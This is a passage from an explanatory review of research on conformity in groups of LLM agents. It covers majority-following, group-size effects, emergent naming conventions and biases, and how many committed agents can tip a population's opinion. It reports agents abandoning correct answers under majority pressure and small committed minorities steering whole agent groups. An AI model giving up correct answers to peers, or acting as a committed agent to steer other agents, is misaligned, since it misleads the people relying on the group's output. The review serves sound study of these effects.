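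LLM agents followed majorities more than people did. In LLM groups, following a majority to a better answer even once was associated with a gain from discussion, but following one to a worse answer even once could erase that gain. This association is partly built into the measure, because an agent that adopts a worse answer lowers its group's score unless it changes again. Majority pressure also can't explain every loss, since LLM groups in which all three agents started with the correct answer still lost 0.105 points on average.

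People also seem to be more selective than LLM agents about whom they follow. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), players searched a map for the spot with the highest payoff and could see one another's guesses. LLM agents copied others 77% of the time, while people did so 54% of the time. But the correlation between copying and payoff was 0.25 for LLM agents and 0.69 for people.

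Tak and colleagues had a facilitator give each LLM agent confidence ratings for its peers, based on the actual quality of their current answers. These ratings improved results only modestly, though the best initial answer in each group already scored 0.78 on average, which left limited room for improvement.

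## Does an agent follow the majority less closely in a larger group?

In most of the experiments so far, a handful of peers opposed a single target. An agent in a large population usually sees a mixture of opinions, so how closely it follows the majority also matters. In groups of up to 1,000 agents, most of the tested models from 2023 and 2024 followed the majority less closely as the group grew. Several newer models don't show this decline, and in GPT-4o it disappears when the prompt states how many agents hold each opinion.

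### Choosing between two letters

The main evidence comes from the experiment by De Marzo and colleagues, in which a group of agents starts out evenly divided between two opinions, the letters k and z. On each turn, the researchers pick one agent at random, give it a prompt listing the opinions of "all your friends" (every other agent), and ask which letter it wants to support. Its answer then appears in the lists that later agents see. The agent isn't shown its own current opinion and has no memory of earlier turns.

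The researchers labeled the options with meaningless letters because models were strongly biased toward "yes" when the options were "yes" and "no". Letters still produce a slight bias, so the researchers swapped the two letters at random between turns to cancel it out.

The study covers ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. In groups of 50, with about ten turns per agent, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agents all agreed on a letter in all 20 runs. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku agents never all agreed. Llama 3 70B agents moved clearly toward agreement but didn't reach it before the runs ended.

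A group of 150 Llama 3 70B agents didn't agree either. The researchers split it by the letter each agent supported, repeated the process with each part, and kept splitting the groups that failed to agree. The smaller groups agreed, and one with 25 agents did so quickly.

### The majority force

To explain these outcomes, De Marzo and colleagues measured how often an agent chooses the first letter at each balance of opinion. They express the balance as the collective opinion m, the supporters of the first letter minus those of the second, divided by N. A 60–40 split gives m = 0.2, and unanimity gives m = 1. The results fit this curve:

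P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1 and equals 0 at 0. The majority force β determines how steep the curve is. The table shows how often an agent would join the larger side:

| β | 60–40 split | 75–25 split | Unanimous peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 69% | 88% | 98% |
| 4 | 83% | 98% | over 99.9% |

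When β = 1, an agent that sees a close split joins the larger side about as often as it would by copying one peer at random. A higher β makes it join the larger side more often than that.

An agent with no preference would choose each letter half the time when alone, so its susceptibility is P(m) − ½. With β = 2 and a 60–40 split, that is 19 percentage points.

The curve fits every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leaned slightly against small majorities. For most models, β falls once the group is large enough. The researchers started with ten agents and stopped enlarging a model's groups when β was clearly below 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β never fell that low and was still well above 3.5 with 1,000 agents.

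A fall in β changes an agent's behavior much more when its peers are closely split than when they mostly agree. If β drops from 4 to 2, the agent joins a 60% majority 69% of the time instead of 83%, but it still joins unanimous peers 98% of the time. Experiments that use only unanimous peers could therefore easily miss the drop in β.

The version that De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia published in *Science Advances* in August 2026, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, reports the same decline. According to ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* (2026), the published version also covers ten models from the same three families, with the same size limits. The newest model in the preprint is Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024, so the publication date makes the evidence look more recent than it is.

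### From one agent's choice to a consensus

The curve also predicts what happens to the whole group. If supporting the first letter counts as +1 and the second as −1, an agent's average opinion after its turn is 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh(βm). When this is larger than m, each turn tends to increase the majority. When it is smaller, the majority tends to shrink. The group therefore settles where

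m* = tanh(βm*)

An even split, m* = 0, always satisfies this equation. If β is below 1, it is the only solution. With β = 0.8, for example, a 60–40 majority (m = 0.2) gives tanh(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.16, which is less than 0.2, so the majority shrinks toward an even split.

Above β = 1, a majority can sustain itself. With β = 2, the same 60–40 split gives tanh(0.4) = 0.38, so the majority grows. Putting each result back into the formula gives 0.64, 0.86, 0.94 and 0.95, and the sequence settles at about 0.96, which means 98% of the agents agree. De Marzo and colleagues give the same value of m* for β = 2.

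Full agreement requires a higher β, because an agent sometimes picks the other letter even when all its peers agree. This happens with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), or roughly e^(−2β). If all N agents in a unanimous group took one turn, about N × e^(−2β) of them would break away. That number equals one when

β = ½ ln N

De Marzo and colleagues derive this second threshold from the size of the random fluctuations around m*. If β is above the threshold, ordinary fluctuations soon make the group unanimous, in a time that grows only logarithmically with N. Below it, the time grows exponentially with N, so a large group almost never becomes unanimous.

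The critical group size is the size at which a model's falling β meets the rising threshold:

| Model | Critical group size | β at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000 | above 3.5 at 1,000 agents |

The value for GPT-4 Turbo is easy to check. Half the natural logarithm of 1,000 is 3.45, and an agent with a β of 3.45 breaks with unanimous peers about once in 1,000 turns. In simulations, the time GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree grew slowly with group size, as the theory predicts, but only one run had 1,000 agents.

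A critical size doesn't by itself show that agents follow the majority less closely in larger groups. The threshold rises with N, so a model whose β stayed at 2 in groups of every size would still have a critical size of e⁴, or about 55.

Most members of a group above the critical size can still agree. With β = 2, a group of 1,000 would fail to reach unanimity, but about 979 of its members would agree at any one time. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* (2026), a press release on the study, describes groups that are too large as splitting into two factions, which fits a group whose β has fallen to about 1.

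De Marzo and colleagues also found that the critical size grows exponentially with a model's MMLU score. This is partly because the critical size is e^(2β), so each increase of 0.35 in β doubles it.

### Following a majority without a belief to give up

An agent in this experiment doesn't see its own current opinion, and neither letter is better than the other. The majority force therefore measures how an agent without a preference picks a letter, not how hard it is to persuade an agent to give up a belief.

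In Dolan (2026), *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, De Marzo says that the setup measures conformity "in its purest form" and that goals or rewards would probably make coordination easier. That seems likely if the agents share a goal, but agents with different goals, or with evidence for different answers, could be harder to coordinate.

The wording of the prompt can also affect how closely an agent follows the majority. De Marzo and colleagues tried five versions of the prompt with groups of 50. GPT-4 Turbo behaved much the same in all of them, but two versions gave Llama 3 70B a very different curve, which the formula doesn't describe well. Llama's critical size of 30 may therefore apply only to some wordings.

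### Do models misread long lists?

An agent can't follow a majority that it fails to detect, and a list with hundreds of lines may be hard to read. De Marzo and colleagues tested this by asking models for the most frequent letter in a sequence of k's and z's, without mentioning friends or opinions. In the harder version, each letter made up between 40% and 60% of the sequence. The table shows how often five of the models were right:

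| Model | 51 letters | 201 letters | 501 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84% | 85% | 80% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.5% | 77.5% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 79.5% | 76% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.5% | 79% | 75% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.5% | 90% | 93% |

The researchers conclude that the decline in β comes from the social nature of the original prompt and not just from poor counting. The result for GPT-3.5 Turbo supports this well, since the model counts about as accurately as the others but barely follows majorities. The other results are less clear. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, which have the lowest critical sizes in the previous table, got slightly worse with longer sequences, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got better.

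Still, these counting errors are too small to explain the decline. If a model always names the letter it takes to be more common, and its mistakes follow the same S-shaped curve, an accuracy of 76% on these sequences corresponds to a majority force (β) of about 6.5. GPT-4o was that accurate with 501 letters, but its majority force had already fallen to about 2.2 in a group of 80.

A plain sequence may be easier to read than a list that pairs each letter with a random name. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) therefore added a sentence to the original prompt stating how many agents held each opinion. With this tally, GPT-4o's β no longer fell as the group grew. Itkin concludes that the decline was due to a limit on how well the model reads the list.

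Another of Itkin's tests complicates this conclusion. When the prompt asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, its β didn't fall with group size either, so it can find the majority in a long list when asked to. Perhaps it doesn't count carefully when the prompt asks which opinion it wants to support. That would explain why it follows a stated tally but follows the majority less closely when it has only a long list.

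The tally might also work by drawing attention to the majority or suggesting that the model should follow it. Itkin acknowledges that the extra sentence could do this but didn't test for it separately. If the tally instead works by supplying the count, agents that see poll results or vote totals should not show the decline, however large their group is.

### Newer models

Itkin also measured how β changes with group size in six models, some of them newer than those in the original study:

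| Model | β as the group grows | Group size at which β reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | stays at the maximum | none |
| GLM-5.2 | stays at the maximum | none |
| DeepSeek-chat | stays at about 1.9 | none |
| GPT-4 Turbo | falls slowly | about 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | falls | about 900 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | falls | about 1,600 |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 picked up even weak majorities at every group size, so the decline isn't a general property of language models.

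The sizes in this table aren't comparable with the earlier critical sizes of 30, 80 and 1,000, because Itkin uses the lower threshold, β = 1. For example, DeepSeek-chat's β never falls to 1, so Itkin gives it an infinite critical size. With the ½ ln N threshold, a constant β of 1.9 gives a critical size of about 45. Both figures are consistent with the same behavior, in which about 97% of the agents would agree in a group of any size, but groups much larger than 45 would rarely be unanimous.

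Itkin's data also suggest that a single β may not describe a model well at every split. Agents followed a 75–25 majority every time, at every group size, but the curve with β = 1 predicts that they would do so only 73% of the time. In models whose β falls that low, β seems to describe behavior only at close splits. A large group of these agents might fail to form a majority from an even start but keep a clear majority that already exists.

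*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* provides even stronger evidence against a general decline, since larger groups had, if anything, more influence on their members. It tested Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500. As group size increased, the majority force stayed about the same or rose slightly. The models' built-in preference for one of the opinions, which this study adds to the curve as a second parameter, tended to weaken.

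The opinions and the prompt may have contributed to the different result, along with the newer models. This study used three pairs of meaningful opinions, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels, and its prompt described the other agents as AI assistants instead of friends. Testing the same three models with the letters k and z would show whether the models or the opinions caused the difference.

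### Agents that already have an answer

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, studied agents that already had a position. In the prompt, they asked the model a yes-or-no question and told it which answer it had given before, though they had assigned that answer themselves. They then told it what percentage of its ten peers had given the opposite answer, so it did not have to count answers in a list.

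The researchers compared the results with the majority-vote model, a classical model of opinion change in which an agent adopts whatever view most of its neighbors hold. Such an agent switches once more than 50% of its peers disagree, whichever answer it started with. Gemini 1.5 Flash usually needed far more disagreement. The table shows the percentage of opposing peers at which it switched half the time on questions about green energy:

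| Type of question | From yes to no | From no to yes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 85% | 63% | 74% |
| Beliefs | 69% | 68% | 69% |
| Attitudes | 63% | 93% | 78% |
| Opinions | 80% | 62% | 71% |
| Intentions | 77% | 84% | 80% |

The flip rate follows an S-shaped curve here too, but its midpoint depends on whether the agent is switching from "yes" to "no" or from "no" to "yes". Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call this a persuasion asymmetry and relate it to human tendencies such as negativity bias, in which people give more weight to negative information. They also argue that values are the hardest type of commitment to change from "yes" to "no" but among the easiest to change from "no" to "yes".

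A simpler explanation is that the model already prefers one of the answers. A preference for "yes" would make it harder to move the model from "yes" to "no" than from "no" to "yes", without any special psychology of values. The wording of the questions could create such a preference. One attitude question reads, "Is your feeling toward green energy positive because of its financial benefits?" A model might favor "no" because it doesn't claim to have feelings, or because there are other reasons to support green energy.

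Averaging the two directions roughly cancels out this kind of preference. The averages range from 69% to 80%, so the types of question differ much less than they do in the separate columns. All are also well above 50%, as one would expect if the model tends to stick to the answer it supposedly gave before. The agents in De Marzo and colleagues' study couldn't show this tendency because they never saw their own opinion.

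GPT-4o mini was much easier to sway. On the questions about the economics of green energy, it typically switched when only 40% to 50% of its peers disagreed. Its behavior also differed between the two directions. A rule that describes how one model responds to a divided group may therefore be badly wrong for another.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert then used the question about financial benefits in networks of 100 Gemini agents. When 80% of the agents started with "no", the others joined them in every run. When 80% started with "yes" and every agent saw all the others, the group never reached a consensus. The single-agent results predict both outcomes. For this kind of question, Gemini switched to "no" when about 55% of its peers disagreed with it but needed about 95% to switch to "yes", so an 80% majority was large enough only for the switch to "no".

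The single-agent tests always used ten peers, so they show the effect of the share of peers who disagree with the agent, but not the effect of group size. Changing "10 peers" to "1,000 peers" in the same prompt and keeping the percentages the same could test group size with almost no change in the prompt's length.

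## Can a group's outcome change with its size when its members are no easier to persuade?

A group's decision can change as the group grows even if each member responds to the others exactly as before. Flint and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, August 2026) showed this with simulated populations of LLM agents. They fixed in advance how an agent responds to its past encounters, so only the number of agents could change the outcome. In one case, groups of three settled on the favored word about 60% of the time, and groups of 1,000 did so every time. In another, only populations of at least six agents came to favor the word that their members initially disfavored.

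### The naming game

The naming game is a model of how a population comes to share a word without anyone in charge. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic version. Each agent keeps a list of words for the same object. A speaker picks a word from its list and sends it to a random listener. If the listener already has that word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds the word to its list. After enough encounters, the whole population uses one word.

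In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had LLM agents play a version of the naming game used in experiments with people, in which both members of a pair choose at the same time. Groups of 24 agents, choosing among ten letters, came to agree on one. Some letters won much more often than others, even with Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose first choices showed no significant preference among the letters.

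In the two-word game that Flint and colleagues used, each agent gains 100 points for a match and loses 50 for a mismatch. The prompt describes a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2", and the model has to say what Player 1 should do. An agent's memory covers five encounters, and every partner in it is labelled Player 2, so the agent can't tell whether it has met one other agent or five, or how many there are in total.

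### Fixing how each agent responds

For each of an agent's 1,365 possible histories, Flint and colleagues read off the model's scores for the two words at the point where the answer belongs. They turned these scores into probabilities:

P(A) = e^(a/T) / (e^(a/T) + e^(b/T))

Here a and b are the scores for words A and B, and T is the temperature. A higher temperature makes a model's choices more random. The researchers used T = 0.5 and report similar results at other temperatures.

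The resulting table of 1,365 probabilities is the agent's choice rule. In the simulation, a computer repeatedly picks two agents at random, looks up their probabilities and draws a word for each. It then adds the encounter to both memories, dropping the oldest encounter from any memory that is full. Looking up a number takes far less computation than running a model, so the researchers could simulate groups of two to a million agents, according to Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London.

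The simulated agents behave much like live ones. For each of 64 histories of three encounters, Flint and colleagues compared the stored probabilities for Phi-4, a Microsoft model, with 1,000 live answers. Four of the 64 differed significantly at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three. In three combinations of model and word pair, simulated and live populations also favored the same word to a similar degree at each size tested.

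Agents follow the same choice rule at every group size, so size changes only which histories of interaction they have. Two agents who only meet each other have matching memories. In a large population, an agent's next partner has probably met entirely different agents, so the two may have learned to expect different words.

### Why larger groups are more predictable

Flint and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a Qwen model, on 11 word pairs from a benchmark of social stereotypes. With an empty memory, GPT-4o has no preference between "White" and "African". Its populations nevertheless favored "African", and did so more consistently as they grew:

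| Agents | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of settling on "African" | 0.599 | 0.720 | 0.981 | 1.00 |

The other word pairs and models showed the same trend, but the population size at which the outcome became certain varied widely. Llama populations of only two agents settled on the same word every time when choosing between "short" and "tall". When QwQ-32B agents chose between "Black" and "White", chance still affected the result in populations of up to about 10,000.

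Majority voting shows why size has this effect. Suppose each voter independently prefers option A with probability 55%:

| Voters | Average share for A | Typical deviation from that average | Probability that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 29 points | 57% |
| 101 | 55% | 5 points | 84% |
| 1,001 | 55% | 1.6 points | 99.9% |

Each voter is as likely to choose A in a small group as in a large one. Chance affects the result less in larger groups because the vote share's typical deviation from its expected value is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters. Chance easily outweighs a five-point advantage among three voters, but almost never does among 1,001.

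In the naming game, agents also learn from one another's chance choices. In a small group, a word that gets slightly ahead soon fills most agents' memories, and the group agrees on it within a few rounds. In a large group, chance runs of one word in some pairs offset runs of the other word elsewhere, so the population has time to move toward the word that the agents' choice rule favors.

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, observed the same shift when GPT-4o agents named an object "Dog" or "Cat". With eight agents, the winner varied from run to run. With 800, "Cat" won consistently. Tanaka also derived an approximate formula for a simple model in which each listener moves part of the way toward the word it hears:

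P(favored word wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Nh/α))

Suppose speakers have a bias of h = 0.01 in log-odds toward one word, and a listener moves by α = 0.2 each time, on a scale from 0 to 1. A speaker otherwise evenly torn between the words then says the favored one 50.25% of the time, a bias that would be very hard to detect in a single agent. Yet with the same h and α, the favored word wins in 60% of groups of eight agents, 73% of groups of 20 and 99% of groups of 100.

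By this formula, a bias half as strong needs a group twice as large to have the same effect, while in a vote it needs a group about four times as large. This is because the bias in Tanaka's model acts on every message, whereas a voter's preference acts only once.

Tanaka's formula doesn't fit every naming game. When fitted to the GPT-4o result for "African" at three agents, it predicts 79% at ten agents and over 99.9% at 100, a faster rise than Flint and colleagues found. One likely reason is that the formula assumes a constant bias, while the bias of Flint and colleagues' agents changes with what they remember.

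### How a group can choose the word its members disfavor

The voting analogy explains how a group amplifies a preference its members already have, but not how it creates or reverses one. If every voter is neutral, A wins half the time in a group of any odd size, and if most voters prefer B, enlarging the group makes B more likely to win.

Flint and colleagues found that, in populations of 24 agents, both Llama and GPT-4o amplified an initial preference for "Mexican" over "American", developed a preference for "African" where there had been none, and reversed an initial preference for "straight" over "gay". In Llama, this reversal occurred only in populations of six or more, so a test with five agents would have missed it. Flint, quoted by Quadir, warns that current safety tests may overlook other risks that appear only at particular group sizes.

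The direction of the effect also depends on the model. Individual agents of all four models had nearly the same initial tendency when choosing between "her" and "his", but populations of Phi-4 and QwQ-32B settled on "her", while those of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

Reversal is possible because an agent's initial preference governs only its first choice. Every later choice depends on its history, and the model may lean the other way once it has one. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can make small and large groups choose differently. Suppose that agents remember only their last encounter and follow these rules:

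- With an empty memory, an agent picks A 70% of the time.
- After a match, it repeats the same word.
- After a mismatch, it picks B 60% of the time.

Two agents who meet only each other agree immediately on A 49% of the time and on B 9%. In the other 42% of cases, they keep trying until they match, and they settle on A in 31% of those. Overall, the pair settles on A about 62% of the time.

Now suppose that a very large population follows the same rules and that everyone meets a new random partner in each round. If a share x of the agents picks A in one round, the share in the next is

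next x = x² + 0.4 × 2x(1 − x)

The x² term counts agents who matched on A and will repeat it. The rest of the formula counts the 40% of mismatched agents who will pick A next. Starting from 70%, the share choosing A falls to 66%, 61%, 57%, 52% and 47%, and keeps falling toward zero, so the large population settles on B.

Groups of equally susceptible agents can make opposite choices because they differ in size. A pair often agrees on A before the lean toward B has any effect. A large population can't do this, because some of its members always mismatch in the early rounds, and each round of mismatches moves more agents to B.

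### Predicting the outcome in very large groups

Flint and colleagues did the same kind of calculation for the real choice rules, with all 1,365 histories instead of a single share. Their equation is a mean-field equation, which means that it describes a population so large that chance averages out completely:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents that have history k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with history i ends up with history k after meeting an agent with history j. The first term subtracts the agents that leave history k, since each encounter updates their memory. The double sum adds the agents that arrive at history k from every possible meeting. When arrivals and departures balance for every history, the shares stop changing.

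Full agreement on either word is one such balanced state. It is stable if a few agents with different memories soon return to the agreed word, and unstable if the number of dissenting agents grows. For Llama, Flint and colleagues calculated that agreement on "gay" is stable and agreement on "straight" is not, which fits the reversal in larger populations.

For GPT-4o, agreement on "White" and on "African" are both stable. A large population that already agreed on "White" would keep using it unless enough committed agents pushed for "African". But a large population that starts with empty memories always ends up with "African". Predicting the winner from the equation therefore requires knowing the population's starting state.

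Whether such an outcome counts as a social norm may also depend on group size. In *In Search of Machine Normativity*, Anagnou and Salge (2026) propose that a norm must be partly arbitrary, so that similar groups can end up with different ones. A stable alternative doesn't satisfy this condition if no group reaches it from a similar start. Groups of ten GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" meet the condition because they can settle on either word, but groups of a thousand don't, even though their agents follow the same choice rule.

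Some large populations never agree. When Llama agents choose between the words "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable, so large populations keep using both, though small ones can still reach agreement by chance. Agents that see the whole group can also fail to agree when there are too many of them, and in several models this failure coincides with a weaker tendency to follow the majority. But the Llama result shows that a group can stop agreeing as it grows without any such weakening, so a large group's failure to agree is poor evidence that its members have become harder to persuade.

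### Fixed partners, more options and real conversation

The agents in these simulations are all copies of one model, they choose between only two words, and any agent can meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) relaxed the last condition by putting the same choice rules into networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, where each agent could meet only certain others. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word usually won regardless of the network.

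Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. The table shows how often its populations settled on "she" instead of "he":

| Agents | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can meet anyone | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Each agent has four fixed partners | 29% | 5% | 0% |

Both kinds of population became more predictable as they grew, but in opposite directions. Group size alone therefore doesn't determine the outcome, even when the agents' choice rule is known.

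Fixed partners also helped some populations agree. Llama populations of 1,000 or more never agreed on "young" or "old" when anyone could meet anyone, but always did when each agent had four fixed partners. When Passaro and colleagues kept four partners per agent but reshuffled them before every encounter, the populations again failed to agree. Agreement had apparently depended on neighbors building up similar memories by meeting repeatedly.

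The effect of the other two conditions is less clear. In experiments with ten letters, Ashery and colleagues showed that neutral agents can develop a collective preference when they have more than two options, but not how that preference grows as the group increases from a handful of agents to thousands. Flint and colleagues did not test populations that mix different models, whose choice rules could favor different options.

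Deployed agents also exchange more than single words. In a smaller experiment, Flint and colleagues had agents give a brief reason for each choice, which became part of the memory of the encounter. Neutral agents again developed a collective preference, and it again grew stronger with group size. The longer messages made large populations too expensive to run, and the researchers did not establish whether a group that exchanges reasons can also reverse its members' initial preference.

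## How many committed agents does it take to move a group as it grows?

A committed agent keeps its position whatever others say. Five of them might change the opinion of a group of 20 but have almost no effect on a group of 2,000. In large populations, the share of committed agents needed to change the group's opinion tends to be roughly constant, so their number has to grow in proportion to the group. In small groups, the required share can rise or fall as the group grows.

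### The human benchmark

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. The groups played the naming game for money, choosing names for a pictured face. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates began to enter the same alternative name every time.

In five groups, the confederates made up at most 21% of the members and failed, with an average of only 6% of the other players using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, the confederates made up 25% to 31% of the members, and between 72% and 100% of the other players adopted their name. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

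These groups were too similar in size to show whether the number or the share of confederates mattered. *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) addresses this question with simulations in which each agent remembers the last 12 names it heard and uses the most common one. The tipping point was 24.2% committed agents in every population from 1,000 to 100,000, or 242 committed agents in the smallest and 24,200 in the largest.

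A fixed number of committed agents loses its effect as the group grows because the other agents meet them less often. If five agents in a group of 20 are committed, about a quarter of an ordinary agent's partners use the new name. Hearing that name in at least seven of 12 encounters is enough for the agent to switch and start spreading it. The probability of this is about 2% in the group of 20, but below one in 100 million with five committed agents in a group of 200.

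Centola and colleagues don't expect 25% to apply everywhere. In their simulations, the tipping point was about 40% when agents remembered 100 encounters and below 10% when they valued the new name twice as much as the old one.

### Tipping points in the naming game

Ashery and colleagues ran the same kind of test with LLM agents playing the naming game with two names. Every ordinary agent began with a memory full of successful encounters using one name, and the committed agents always used the other. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that switched the group to their name, and their share of the group. The "stronger" name is the one groups more often settle on when they start with empty memories.

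| Model | Group size | To replace the stronger name | To replace the weaker name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to the human benchmark. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents, while Llama 2 groups gave up the stronger one only when committed agents outnumbered the others two to one.

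The group of 48 used a different model and a shorter memory, so the table doesn't show the effect of size. The 2% in that group was a single agent, the smallest possible minority. A group of 500 might also need only one agent to tip it, or it might need ten, which is again 2%.

*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of committed agents needed to tip populations of different sizes, using Phi-4 and smaller models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. As populations grew, this share rose for some combinations of model and words and fell for others. Above a certain population size, it stopped changing.

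The researchers attribute this pattern to the same shift that makes large groups more predictable. As a group grows, chance matters less and its collective preference, which can favor either the established word or the new one, matters more. A tipping point measured with 24 agents could therefore be too high or too low for a population of thousands.

Flint and colleagues then calculated tipping points for very large populations with a mean-field equation, which reproduced the stable values from their simulations. For one pair of emotion words, a committed group of 3% was enough to move DeepSeek agents in one direction, but the reverse change required more than 63%. For another pair, the thresholds were 21% and 29%.

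### Where the committed agents sit

In these populations, any agent can meet any other. Passaro and colleagues also measured tipping points in networks of 10,000 simulated agents, where some agents had many more partners than others. In the most uneven network, the median tipping point was 3% when the committed agents had the most partners, 16% when the researchers placed them at random and 35% when they had the fewest.

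Although these percentages differ widely, the agents they represent account for similar shares of encounters. The network's best-connected 2.5% have 55 partners on average, compared with 8.6 for all agents. If encounters are spread evenly over the links, the best-connected 3% fill roughly 18% of the places in encounters, a random 16% fill about 16%, and the least-connected 35%, with four or five partners each, fill about 17%. This is a rough calculation from medians, but it suggests that a committed group's share of encounters matters more than its share of agents.

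Passaro and colleagues measured tipping points at only one population size. If committed agents' influence depends on their share of encounters, a fixed number of them could keep that influence in a growing network as long as they gained partners at the same rate as the network grew.

### Why a group can stay on the side its members disfavor

An agent in the naming game meets one partner at a time, whereas agents in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* see the whole group's opinions. The researchers tested nine models in groups of 50 on 100 pairs of opinions, from "globalism" and "nationalism" to "cats" and "dogs". For almost all combinations, the agents' choices fit the curve

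P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

As before, m is the collective opinion and β is the majority force. The new term, h, is the model's built-in bias, which is positive if the model favors the first opinion. This bias acts like extra support for the favored opinion. For example, with h = 0.1, an agent is equally likely to choose either opinion when m = −0.1, where 45% of its peers support the first opinion and 55% the second.

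The group settles where

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

With β = 2 and h = 0.1, the group can settle into either of two states. In one, about 99% of the agents hold the opinion they are biased toward (m = 0.97). In the other, about 97% hold the opposite opinion (m = −0.93). Each agent in the second state is slightly biased against the majority opinion but still adopts it 97% of the time because nearly all its peers hold it. A group that starts with more than about 60% support for the disfavored opinion tends to stay on that side.

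A strong enough bias removes this possibility. The disfavored majority can last only if β is above 1 and the size of h is below

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the limit is 0.27.

To test the limit, the researchers took 20 random opinion pairs for each model and started groups with 95% of the agents on the disfavored side. The groups generally stayed there when the bias was below the limit and moved to the favored side when it was above. The bias was below the limit for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with the Gemini model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini.

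### Why the tipping point is a ratio

Suppose S committed agents who support the first opinion join N ordinary agents, most of whom hold the second. The ordinary agents respond to the opinion of the combined group:

M = (Nm + S) / (N + S) = (m + z) / (1 + z), where z = S/N

They settle where m = tanh[β(M + h)]. These equations depend on N and S only through their ratio z, so doubling both N and S leaves the equations unchanged if β and h stay the same.

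As z increases, the point where the old majority can settle moves closer to the dividing line. At the tipping point the two meet and disappear, and the ordinary agents can settle only on the committed agents' side. This happens when

z = β / cosh²[β(M + h)] − 1

where M is the combined opinion at which the two points meet. Solving the equations for β = 2 gives the following values:

| Bias of the ordinary agents | Tipping ratio (z) | Committed agents for 50 ordinary ones | For 500 |
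|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the committed agents' opinion (h = 0.1) | 0.11 | 6 | 55 |
| None (h = 0) | 0.19 | 10 | 95 |
| Against it (h = −0.1) | 0.28 | 15 | 142 |

These ratios compare committed agents with ordinary ones. Committed agents make up about 10%, 16% and 22% of the whole group, and these percentages are the ones to compare with the human benchmark of 25%.

The researchers tested the prediction by adding up to 30 committed agents to 50 ordinary ones, first on one side and then on the other. The observed tipping points were close to the predicted ones on average, with some scatter among individual opinion pairs. Because the test always used 50 ordinary agents, it supports the formula at that size but doesn't directly show that a group of 500 needs ten times as many committed agents.

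Proportional growth also requires β and h to stay constant, and both can change with group size. In several older models, the majority force β falls as the group grows. With no bias, if β fell from 2 in a group with 50 ordinary agents to 1.5 in a group with 500, the tipping ratio would fall from 0.19 to 0.10. The larger group would then need about 50 committed agents instead of 95.

In the three models that the researchers measured at several group sizes, however, β stayed constant or rose slightly as the group grew, and the bias weakened. A higher β makes an existing majority harder to overturn. At β = 2.5 with no bias, the tipping ratio is 0.26. A weaker bias makes it easier to move the group to an opinion it disfavors and harder to move it back. The required share of committed agents could therefore rise or fall with group size, depending on which change has the larger effect and which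 opinion those agents support.

A group may keep its new opinion after the committed agents leave. When 35 committed agents joined a group of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that supported "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification", the group changed sides and did not change back after the committed agents left. In a similar group, 225 committed agents shifted support from renewable to non-renewable energy, but the group returned to its original opinion after they left because the model's bias was too strong for the new majority to last.

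### One persuader in a network

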